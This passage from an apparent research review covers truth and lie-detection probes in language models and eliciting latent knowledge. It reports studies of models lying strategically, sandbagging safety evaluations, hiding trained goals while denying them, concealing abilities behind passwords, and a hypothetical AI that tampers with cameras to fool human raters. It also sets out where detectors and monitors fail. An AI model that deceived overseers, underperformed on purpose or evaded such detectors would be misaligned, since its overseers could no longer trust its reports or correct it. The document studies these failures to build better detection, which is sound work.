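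A conversation can reverse a truth direction. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) examined a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B. The direction was fitted partly on prompts with an "opposite day" instruction, which lowers the model's accuracy on general facts from 99% to 12%, so the direction could not simply track the answer the model was about to give. Even so, factual and non-factual answers swapped positions along the direction after a conversation about consciousness. The model's own answers changed too. After a conversation about chakras, its accuracy on questions about them fell from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts was still 95%. The reversal could happen if the direction tracks what the conversation has established, or what a speaker in it would say next, but it should not happen if the direction tracks only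 truth.

Some effects of context have little to do with what the text establishes. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on factual questions fell from 79.4% to 22.4% after counterfactual statements. Accuracy also fell after true statements, and even after the model read its own earlier answer. These results come from the model's outputs rather than from probes, but they resemble Schouten and colleagues' finding that random letters changed a truth score without giving the model any information.

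None of the three readings fits all the results. The "plain truth" reading fails because premises, conversations and perhaps tags change a claim's score without changing whether it is true. The "what comes next" reading does better, and may well explain the denied picture descriptions and the protection gap. But it does not easily explain why the model could play Darwin fluently while its scores for Darwin's mistakes hardly moved, or why the push moved supported and contradicted hypotheses in opposite directions. The signal is probably best described as "true according to this text, with the model's own knowledge filling in whatever the text leaves open", combined with substantial sensitivity to wording and to the mere presence of other text. When a statement appears on its own, the score depends on the model's knowledge rather than on surrounding text, which is why such a signal can look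 like plain truth in most of the earlier experiments.

No study has yet properly separated the last two readings, that the signal tracks likelihood and that it tracks what the text establishes. Researchers could put the same unfamiliar claim into matched prompts that assert it, deny it, quote it from an unreliable speaker or present it as fiction, and word the prompts so that the claim has the same perplexity each time it reappears. A likelihood signal would then stay the same across the prompts, while a signal of what the text establishes would rise only after the assertion and, perhaps, inside the fiction.

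## What this means for lie detection

To lie, a model has to assert something that it represents as false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses much the same definition, and adds that the model must represent the statement as false in the context where it makes it, not just in some other conversation. The model doesn't have to intend to mislead. The statement doesn't have to be false either, because a "knowing falsehood", as *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses the term, can happen to be true. If a model represents Lima as a city in Chad and tells a user that Lima is in Peru, it has lied, even though what it said is true.

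An honest error is a false statement that the model does not represent as false. *DecepEval* (2026), a test for coding agents, counts an agent as deceptive if it sees a test fail and then reports that the work is complete. If the agent accurately describes the checks it ran, and someone later finds a bug that those checks missed, *DecepEval* treats this as an honest error.

When a model has been given a role, its false statements can also be easy to mislabel as lies. In one case from *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent and falsely assured the president that some documents were secure. It also described the agent's posture and tone of voice, as if it were writing fiction. In another case, a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model. It was so hard to persuade Gemini otherwise that the prompt may have changed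 what it believed about itself, which would make its answers honest errors.

### A familiarity detector at work

Suppose a model makes 100 statements, 70 of them true and 30 false. Of the false ones, 20 are lies and 10 are honest errors. The table sorts the statements by whether the claim is common in the training text. (All the numbers are illustrative.)

| | Familiar claim | Unfamiliar claim |
|---|---|---|
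| **True** | 50, all honest | 20, all honest |
| **False** | 15: 12 lies and 3 honest errors | 15: 8 lies and 7 honest errors |

One of the familiar lies might be to tell a user that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon because the user already thinks so. One of the unfamiliar truths might be that Hunstanworth is in County Durham. Three perfect detectors, each for a different property, would give these results:

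| Detector flags | Statements flagged | Lies caught, out of 20 | Honest statements flagged, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar claims | 35 | 8 | 27 |
| False claims | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Claims the model represents as false | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The familiarity detector flags every honest report of an obscure fact and misses all 12 familiar lies. It flags 35 statements and catches 8 lies, while flagging 35 statements at random would catch 7 on average. Yet it would score perfectly on an easy test with only familiar truths and unfamiliar lies.

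The false-claim detector catches every lie, but a third of the statements it flags are honest errors. It would protect users from false information, but it could not show whether the model was dishonest or just wrong.

### Probes for strategic deception

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, looked for a signal of the intention to deceive instead of a signal of truth. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) reused and described the method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The training data are simple facts from Azaria and Mitchell's collection. Each fact appears twice as the model's reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to tell which instruction the model received. Its input excludes the last five tokens of the reply,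 so it might include "The blue whale is the" but not "largest".

Both copies in this design contain the same words about the same subject, so two kinds of familiarity, corpus frequency and recognition of the subject, cannot predict the label. But a true statement is less expected after an instruction to deceive, and the instruction itself separates the two groups perfectly.

In one test scenario, a model plays a trading bot that trades on an inside tip against company policy and then has to tell its boss whether it had inside information. In another, a model deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999.

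Cooney and colleagues put the detection rate at 96% or more of deceptive replies, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. When they repeated the work, they found that the published code did not set the threshold as the paper described. The code took the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled from all the harmless replies, when it should have first averaged the scores within each reply. After they corrected this, the detection rate on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

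The probe did much worse in Gemma 2 9B, where Natarajan and colleagues tested it on ten sets of honest and deceptive replies. Its AUC averaged 0.689 across the ten sets. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie, but 0.518 on deliberate underperformance and 0.374 on questions that pressure the model to contradict facts it knows. Changing the pair of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in such probes' performance, and changing the facts for only 2.5%. The best single pair raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each test set raised it to 0.797, but this requires knowing the results in advance.

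Probes trained on part of a test set had AUCs of at least 0.993 on the rest in nine cases out of ten. The activations therefore separate honest and deceptive replies, but a probe trained on other data often misses the difference, as Ying and colleagues' factual probes did with sycophantic lies. Natarajan and colleagues also cite earlier findings that such probes often flag harmless fiction and role-play.

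### Testing detectors on false characters

To test detectors on a model's own falsehoods, von Klinski and colleagues first had to decide what the model believes. They used its default belief, the answer it consistently gives as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They sampled five answers to each question and dropped the question if the model's answer did not match the facts. Any statement that contradicts the default belief counts as a lie, even if it suits a character the model is playing. This definition is broader than the one above. They chose it for safety, because a false claim misinforms the user whatever led the model to make it.

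One study used prompts for 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a Harry Potter wizard and an astronomer who follows Ptolemy. Each character had about 100 questions on which it would contradict the facts, such as whether the Earth travels around the Sun. Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models answered every question twice, once as the assistant and once in character, for a total of 8,916 answers.

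A probe could sort these answers perfectly just by detecting which prompt came first. To prevent this, von Klinski and colleagues also put both answers after the character's prompt. They then built three tests in which truth runs against some other property that a probe might have learned:

- For likelihood, the model plays a game that rewards false answers. After 16 rounds, most of them answered falsely, it finds the false answer more likely every time.
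- For the character's belief, the model plays someone who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 but may or may not say so.
- For compliance, the prompt demands an answer in square brackets, and the choice is between a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets.

The table gives AUCs for Llama for eight earlier probes, a version of the plain-facts probe adapted to chat, and von Klinski and colleagues' own probe.

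| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false facts, some negated | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same facts as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after "honest" or "untruthful" instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
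| Stories in which a character has a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
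| Von Klinski and colleagues' own data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Six of the earlier probes score well with separate prompts, but two of them fall below chance when the prompt is the same. The "Did you lie?" probe drops from 0.901 to 0.328. The same probe reaches 0.991 when both answers follow the helpful assistant's prompt, so the drop is not just because the model is reading an answer it would not have written in that context.

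Of the three tests, the likelihood test comes closest to testing familiarity, though it measures only how expected an answer is in its context. Both plain-facts probes pass it, which fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that training on negated statements stops a probe from relying on text probability. The "dishonest" instructions probe fails. With separate prompts, the honest answer was the more likely one in 83% of pairs, so a detector of likely text would also have done well on those pairs.

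Compliance is the most common problem. In Llama, eight of the nine earlier probes rank most of the correct answers below the wrong ones when the wrong ones follow the instruction. The ninth scores 0.956, but this doesn't show that it works, because it ranks the separate-prompt answers backwards. The problem depends on the model, since some of these probes pass the compliance test in at least one of the Gemma models. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passes all three tests but has an AUC of only 0.171 when the prompt is the same, so it must also be picking up something else.

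### How far better training data help

The new probe trains on affirmative facts, negated facts and examples where the prompt requires a wrong answer. For instance, a prompt might contain an instruction to answer "No" to everything, followed by the question of whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" is labelled honest and "No" a lie, even though "No" follows the instruction and the model assigns it more than 99% of the probability. The probe uses the activations at the end-of-reply marker, which is always the same token.

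Perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are unsurprising, because the training data separate truth from both properties. The results on the characters are better evidence. When both answers had the same prompt, the new probe scored 0.976 in Llama, 0.900 in Gemma 3 and 0.988 in Gemma 4.

In Llama, much of the improvement on the characters came from moving the plain-facts probe from the statement's last word to the end marker, which raised its AUC from 0.607 to 0.898. The forced wrong answers added less than 0.1. These answers mattered much more in Gemma 4, where the probe adapted to chat had an AUC of only 0.215 without them.

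The new probe performed worst on fictional characters, and its score fell to 0.693 on the wizard in Gemma 3. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the training text describes these imaginary worlds at such length that their facts get mixed up with real ones. If so, even this probe is still weak on familiar falsehoods. But it performed well on another character they class as fictional, who comes from a world in which the Nazis won the war.

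### When truth and the expected answer coincide

When a probe has an AUC near 0 on a deception test, the fault may lie in its training data, though the score can suggest that the model has stopped representing the truth. Jayabahu shows this with a simple game. A prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite value.

| Who asks | Secret value | Expected answer |
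|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

With allies, the secret value and the expected answer are always equal. Researchers who train a probe only on allies therefore give it exactly the same labels whichever of the two they want it to find. With rivals the two are always opposite, so for any such probe

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{expected answer}} = 1-\text{AUC}_{\text{truth}}$$

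Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained on allies had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth, and so 0.994 for the expected answer. A probe trained on both allies and rivals had an AUC of 1.000 for the truth on the same activations, so the truth could still be read from them. Adding rivals to the probe's training data works much like adding negated statements to a set of affirmative ones.

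The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from separating the labels. Since the prompt states the secret value, the probe may only be detecting a stored copy of it. In a harder version, an instructed model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both groups was then at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers. This is evidence against simple copying, although that model lied to rivals only about half the time.

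Natarajan and colleagues' AUC of 0.374 could have a similar cause, but Jayabahu did not test this. The remedy also requires correctly labeled examples of the model lying, and someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying may have none.

### Lies that models learn in training

Most of these tests use prompts to make a model say false things. Cooney and colleagues instead trained 13 models to hide something. One of them acts on the belief that the user is a woman, such as by choosing feminine forms in a French translation, but denies knowing the user's gender. To check that such denials were lies, the researchers kept only cases where the model's written reasoning showed the belief. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. Guessing scores 0.5. The "dishonest" instructions probe fell from 0.85 on prompted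 lies to 0.52 on trained ones, and the "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Another model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the cases were selected using that reasoning.

Hollinsworth and colleagues did much better on seven models of this kind from Cooney and colleagues, plus one of their own. They trained larger probes on about 153,000 conversations, most of which end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" "Yes" and "no" each appear after both honest and deceptive answers, so neither the word nor the earlier lie reveals the label. The best type of probe had AUCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on the last.

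In one comparison, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one of them had it. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones. Familiarity is unlikely to explain this. Training had made both the goal and the denial familiar to the lying model, so a probe that detected unfamiliar claims would tend to miss its lies.

Another result comes from a single model, which Hollinsworth and colleagues trained to steer business customers towards a fictional company and deny doing so, but to behave normally with users on a free plan. The probe caught 94% of its denials to business customers and flagged only 2% of its denials to free users, though the model's exposure to the company was the same in both cases. The researchers suggest that, with free users, the model does not represent itself as having the goal. Because they explain the probe's failure on the eighth model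 in a similar way, it is hard to say what result would count against the probe.

Asking the model whether it had been truthful worked about as well as using the probe. Across the eight models, comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its answers gave a median AUC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

Lies also have to be told apart from ignorance. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapts a police method that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to it. For a multiple-choice question, the method gives each option $j$ a recognition score $r_j$ from the model's activations and compares the highest score with that of the model's answer $\hat{y}$:

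$$D=\max_j r_j-r_{\hat{y}}$$

Suppose the four options score 2.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model picks the second. $D$ is then 2.1 − 0.3 = 1.8, which suggests that the model is hiding an answer. If all four scores were close to 0.2, the model probably would not know the answer. On a model that another team had trained to hide its abilities unless it received a password, $D$ separated hidden answers from unknown ones with an AUC of 0.892, compared with 0.660 for a classifier that used only the text. A high $D$ shows that the model favors an option it did not give, but this could be due to a strong association rather than knowledge.

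### Control sets for a credible evaluation

Each of these control sets rules out one thing, other than lying, that a detector might be reacting to.

| Control set | What it would expose |
|---|---|
| Honest reports of obscure facts, and lies that repeat popular falsehoods | A detector of unfamiliar claims |
| Honest errors | A detector of falsehood in general |
| Fiction and harmless role-play | A detector of anything other than plain fact |
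| Honest and false answers after the same prompt | A detector of the prompt |
| True answers that break an instruction, and false ones that follow it | A detector of disobedience |
| False answers that earlier text has made more likely | A detector of unexpected text |
| New statements and new kinds of lie | A probe that has learned its own training examples |

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses the last of these controls. No statement appears in both its training set and its test set, and it also tests its probes on kinds of lies they were not trained on.

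The first two sets are the hardest to find in existing work. Von Klinski and colleagues keep only questions that the model answers correctly under neutral conditions, as do Cooney and colleagues in their tests of prompted lying. This is a sensible way to establish what the model believes, but it removes honest errors and probably most obscure facts, so half the table in the earlier example would go almost untested.

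The labels need checking too. Cooney and colleagues had a model review a published set of answers in which Llama 3.3 70B supposedly lied to avoid helping with something harmful. The reviewer disagreed with the official answer in 34% of the cases labelled as lies. If the official answer is wrong, the answer labelled as a lie may be true.

### What detectors can support

AUC is a poor measure of how well a detector performs when false alarms have to be rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports had an AUC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of them at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%.

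Cooney and colleagues describe a strong hope for lie detectors, which is that one could support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal" with at least 95% confidence. They consider this far out of reach, even without testing models trained to evade the detectors. Dingeto acknowledges that such a model can defeat the recognition test. A detector would also fail to flag a falsehood that the model had come to believe, as probes did with many of the claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted.

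Detectors could at least help auditors decide which replies to read, along with other tools. If 100 of a model's 100,000 replies are lies, and the corrected figures for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe hold, the probe would catch about 73 of the lies and wrongly flag about 1,000 other replies. Auditors would have to read nearly 15 flagged replies for every lie they found, compared with 1,000 replies picked at random.

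## What this means for eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report what it knows about things that nobody can check. This is more ambitious than lie detection, which judges an answer the model has already given. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, in which an AI guards a diamond.

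### Two kinds of reporter

Part of the system is a predictor, which takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions that lead to the best-rated one. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, yet the predicted video would still look good. But a predictor that correctly predicts a diamond on screen after a theft must have determined that the picture would be misleading, so this information should be somewhere in its computations.

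To extract this knowledge, Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, which reads the predictor's computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on scenes simple enough for them to be sure of the answers. Two different kinds of reporter would do perfectly in this training. A direct translator reports, in human terms, what the predictor has inferred about the diamond. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen, that look identical on camera and so get the same answer from the human simulator.

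Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this worry into theorems. They call an answer $y$ to a question about $Y$ truthful if $Y$ really is $y$, and honest if the system considers no other value more probable:

$$\Pr_A(Y=y\mid o)\ \ge\ \Pr_A(Y=\hat y\mid o)\quad\text{for every }\hat y$$

Here $\Pr_A$ is the system's own probability and $o$ is what it observes. If the graders make mistakes that the system can learn to predict, any system that always earns the highest possible reward will say what the graders think. Even if the graders are right throughout training, training may still produce a system that simulates them, as long as they would make mistakes elsewhere. This second theorem assumes that the training method does not favor any one of the systems that perform equally well, and it shows only that a simulator is possible, not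 that it is likely.

Looking inside the model could supply such a preference, which is one reason researchers are interested in truth directions. But a truth probe is a simple reporter. It reads activations and is trained on statements that people can label, so it could learn to predict what people would say, just as the SmartVault's reporter could.

### Where the reporters disagree

A familiarity detector is not the same as a human simulator, but the two make many of the same mistakes.

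| Statement | Direct translator | Human simulator | Familiarity detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France." | True | True | True |
| "Paris is in Chad." | False | False | False |
| "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon." | False, if the model knows better | True, if the simulated person thinks so | True |
| "The diamond is safe," after hidden tampering | False | True | Depends on what usually happens to diamonds in the training data |

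The reporters give different answers about the Great Wall, and researchers know which answer is right. The reporters also give different answers after hidden tampering, but then nobody outside the model can tell which one to trust. Widely believed falsehoods are therefore the closest researchers can get to testing reporters on hidden tampering with a known answer.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) showed that models of the time readily repeated such falsehoods. It contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, on subjects from health to conspiracies. The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a small GPT-3 answered that a mirror reflects light, and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Larger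 models did better on ordinary trivia questions with the same sentence structure, so the odd phrasing of the questions did not explain the result. Lin and colleagues call these answers imitative falsehoods, meaning false statements that are likely in the training text. A model that gets better at predicting that text should produce more of them.

For more than half of the set, Lin and colleagues dropped questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, which lowers its 58% score. They also counted "No comment" as truthful, which raises it, and only 21% of the answers were both true and informative. These models are long out of date. The questions and reference answers have also been public since 2021, so a newer model may have been trained on them, and a high score could come from familiarity with the corrections.

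### Looking for truth without labels

TruthfulQA measures models' answers, and a model that repeats a superstition might still represent it as false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find such a representation without human labels, because a probe trained without labels cannot learn labelers' mistakes. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

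It starts with yes-or-no questions. For each one, such as "Are cats mammals?", they write one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No", run both through the model and save the activations. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word, so they subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No". Then they fit a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". The fitting minimizes this loss, averaged over the questions:

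$$L=\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2+\min\{p^+,p^-\}^2$$

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalizes hedging. Here are some possible results for the question about cats:

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
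| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

To answer a question, the method averages $p^+$ and $1-p^-$. If $p^+$ is 0.8 and $p^-$ is 0.3, the average is 0.75, so the answer is "Yes". The last two rows have the same loss but give opposite answers, so the method can split the questions into two groups without identifying which group is "Yes". Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. They also describe a way to choose between the assignments that, in principle, needs no labels.

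Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the method was 71.2% accurate. Comparing the models' own probabilities for the two answers was 67.2% accurate, and a probe trained with labels was 83.7% accurate. Burns and colleagues also tried putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed above 80%. Correctly answered questions at the start had much the same effect, so the drop may have happened more because the prompt was unusual than because it was misleading. This weakens the evidence that the model's knowledge survived a misleading context.

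A probe that tracks familiarity could also achieve a low value of this loss. Suppose it scores each version of a claim by its share of their total familiarity. The two scores always add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. If the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon is nine times as familiar as its denial, then $p^+$ is 0.9, $p^-$ is 0.1 and the loss is only 0.01, even though the claim is false.

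### Bananas, sheds and Alice

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved something much more general. Take any property $h$ that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, and let $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$. Then the loss is

$$\left[h-(1-(1-h))\right]^2+\min\{h,1-h\}^2=0+0$$

because one of $h$ and $1-h$ is always 0. The property could be whether "Yes" is true, whether most people think so, or whether the question has an even number of letters. All of them achieve the lowest possible loss.

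Their other theorem covers probes that give probabilities between 0 and 1. Any such probe can be changed to give any set of answers by replacing both probabilities with one minus their value wherever its answer differs from the chosen one. For example, the pair 0.8 and 0.3 becomes 0.2 and 0.7, which turns a "Yes" into a "No" and leaves the consistency term at 0.01. The confidence term changes in Burns and colleagues' formula, but not in the symmetrical version that Farquhar and colleagues used, so under that version the new probe has the same loss as the original.

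The theorems do not show that a linear probe could compute any of these properties, or that fitting a probe would find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The task was to tell whether film reviews were positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of half the texts and "Shed" to the other half, at random. Many of the probes found by contrast-consistent search then perfectly separated the texts by the added word, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Two simpler methods that also use no labels gave the same result. A probe trained with labels still classified the reviews well, so the model's activations still contained information about whether they were positive or negative.

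Real data won't end in "Banana", so Farquhar and colleagues also tried inserting the opinion of a character called Alice, again at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. That looks like a small human simulator, but they point out that the probes might only have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the last word of the text. That would be repetition within the prompt, which is one of the kinds of familiarity at issue here.

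A subtler version left out Alice's opinion of the text in question. Alice sorted texts by topic and always got companies wrong because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies and the right answer for everything else. They differed from the rest only in their random starting values. Matching words cannot explain this result. Accuracy on TruthfulQA also depended on the prompt, and improved when it included instructions to take questions literally and avoid common myths.

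The probes seem to find whichever feature is most prominent once the effect of the "Yes" and "No" endings is removed. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the same diagnosis. Truth may well be prominent on easy questions, which would explain the good early results. On questions about popular misconceptions, there is no particular reason to expect truth to be more prominent than common opinion.

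### Does a model have any reason to track truth?

Tracking truth might help a language model to predict text. Levinstein and Herrmann make this point in reply to some sceptics, who think the search for latent knowledge is hopeless from the start because all a model does is predict the next word. They argue that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected people for reproducing, and people still track the truth in many areas because it helps.

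Whether a model learns to track truth separately from familiarity depends on its training text. A model could predict a flat-earth forum quite well by learning what people write there. But its training text also contains flight times, sunset tables and ships' logs, which are all easier to predict if the Earth is round. Tracking the truth therefore helps the model, even if the forum is much larger than these other sources. If a false claim has no bearing on anything else that people write, knowing that it is false doesn't help prediction, and Krestnikov's equal-frequency training showed that models may then have no preference for the correct answer.

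Representing what other people believe should also help a model with prediction. Farquhar and colleagues give political groups, superstitions and famous people as examples, and expect these representations to be just as consistent as the model's own knowledge. Schouten and colleagues describe some evidence that models do this. In work by Zhu and others, linear probes could read from a model's activations on short stories both what was really the case and what the main character thought. Levinstein and Herrmann's argument is therefore a good answer to the sceptics, but it also suggests that eliciting latent knowledge is harder. If models represent the truth because it is useful, they would represent many beliefs that resemble the truth for the same reason.

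### Four standards for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for distinguishing beliefs from similar representations: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. They did not design the standards with familiarity in mind, but a pure familiarity signal is a good test of them.

A representation that tracks familiarity would probably meet the accuracy standard. The standard requires a representation to be right about things the model can be expected to know, and researchers can only test this on settled, uncontroversial facts, where familiarity and truth nearly coincide. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that claims such as "most people won't benefit from taking multi-vitamins" have to stay out of the test set, although these are the claims on which people would most like to know what a model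 thinks.

Coherence is a harder test for a familiarity signal to pass. A representation of truth should give a statement and its negation opposite values, which early probes failed to do, and it should treat different wordings of one claim alike. It should also follow the laws of probability when claims are combined. If it gives 0.95 to both "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it should give at least 0.90 to the two joined by "and". Hardly anyone has written that combined sentence, so a signal of corpus frequency would put it near zero. A signal of expected wording would also fail, because its value changes when a claim is reworded. But a signal of common opinion would do quite well, because people who accept a claim mostly accept its paraphrases and reject its negation.

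Uniformity means that the same way of reading the representation works for cities, numbers and job candidates. A familiarity signal can meet this requirement, because every text has a perplexity, whatever its subject. It might even be more uniform than a truth signal, which has to draw on different knowledge in each field.

The last standard, use, requires the model to rely on the representation as it would on a belief. Changing a model's verdict from "true" to "false" is too easy a test, since intervening along Marks and Tegmark's likely-text direction could do that too. In a better example from Herrmann and Levinstein, someone going out in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should start to recommend the newspaper. Merely making the sentence less familiar should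 not have that effect. Tests like this are rare, partly because researchers seldom know in enough detail how a model reaches its answer.

A familiarity signal could pass on accuracy and uniformity, the standards most probing experiments check, but it should fail on coherence and use. A representation of what a well-informed person believes could pass on everything except use, and perhaps on use too if the model was trained to answer like such a person.

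### Right inside, wrong outside

Two experiments looked for knowledge that a model has but does not state. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) deliberately created this situation by training models to make systematic errors when the name Bob appears in the prompt and to answer correctly when the name is Alice. Probes trained on Alice's prompts usually still indicated the right answer on Bob's, especially in the middle layers, even when the questions were harder than those used to train the probes.

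The design controls fairly well for two kinds of familiarity. The questions are the same under both names, so a difference between Alice's and Bob's prompts cannot be explained by how often a claim or its subject occurs in the training text. In Bob's prompts the wrong answer is the expected one, so a probe that tracked expected text should have followed Bob. But the design cannot settle whose answer the probe found. The training taught the models that a character called Alice is always right, so the probe may be reporting what Alice would say. Alice's answers are correct on these questions only because somebody had the correct answers and trained the models on them.

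In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, without training them to err. They asked about 1,700 questions on who married someone or who made, published or wrote something, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They measured knowledge by how often a scoring method ranks a correct answer to a question above a wrong one, which is close to computing a separate AUC for each question. "External" methods use only the model's output probabilities, either for the answer itself or for the word "True" when the model judges that answer. The "internal" method is a linear probe on the activations.

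The probe scored higher than every external method in all three models, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, and nobody has explained the difference. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, so Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer by hand. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it.

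This is the clearest evidence in the section that an internal signal can reflect more than how expected an answer is. An answer that never appears in 1,000 attempts is about as unexpected as a plausible answer can be. The probe could still be using another kind of familiarity, such as an association between a book and its author that is too weak to affect what the model writes. It could also be favoring the added answer because that was the only one the model had not written itself. To rule this out, researchers should also add some wrong answers by hand and check that the probe doesn't favor them.

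These models had knowledge that did not reach their outputs, but they were not hiding it in the ordinary sense. The difference may not matter in practice. Using the probe to choose among sampled answers improved accuracy by 12% over the model's usual answer. But the correct answers all came from a public database, so people had already written them down.

### Claims nobody has written down

"Hunstanworth is further north than Edmonton" is true, but many people would guess wrong because Edmonton, in Canada, has colder winters than Hunstanworth, in England. Probably nobody had written this sentence or its negation before, so both have a corpus frequency of about zero, and a detector of corpus frequency could not tell them apart. A detector of association would get the comparison wrong, because "Edmonton" often appears with "north" and "cold" in text.

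A truth signal can carry over to a new claim only if the model can work out the answer and, as Burns and colleagues say of their own method, actually does so as it reads. Familiar facts may require only a lookup, but new claims may take several steps, so a probe at the full stop could read the activations before the model has finished. The model will be unable to work out some claims at all. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* makes a related point, that labels record what people know and not what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has learned nothing about Bissau has no basis for classifying the sentence as true or false. A reporter for new claims would need a way to indicate that the model does not have the answer.

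The best existing evidence comes from arithmetic and counting, where most individual statements are new to the model. Encouragingly, the probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on simple sums also worked on cities. But their probes for short lists of cities barely worked on long ones, and a reporter would have to go from easy cases to hard ones.

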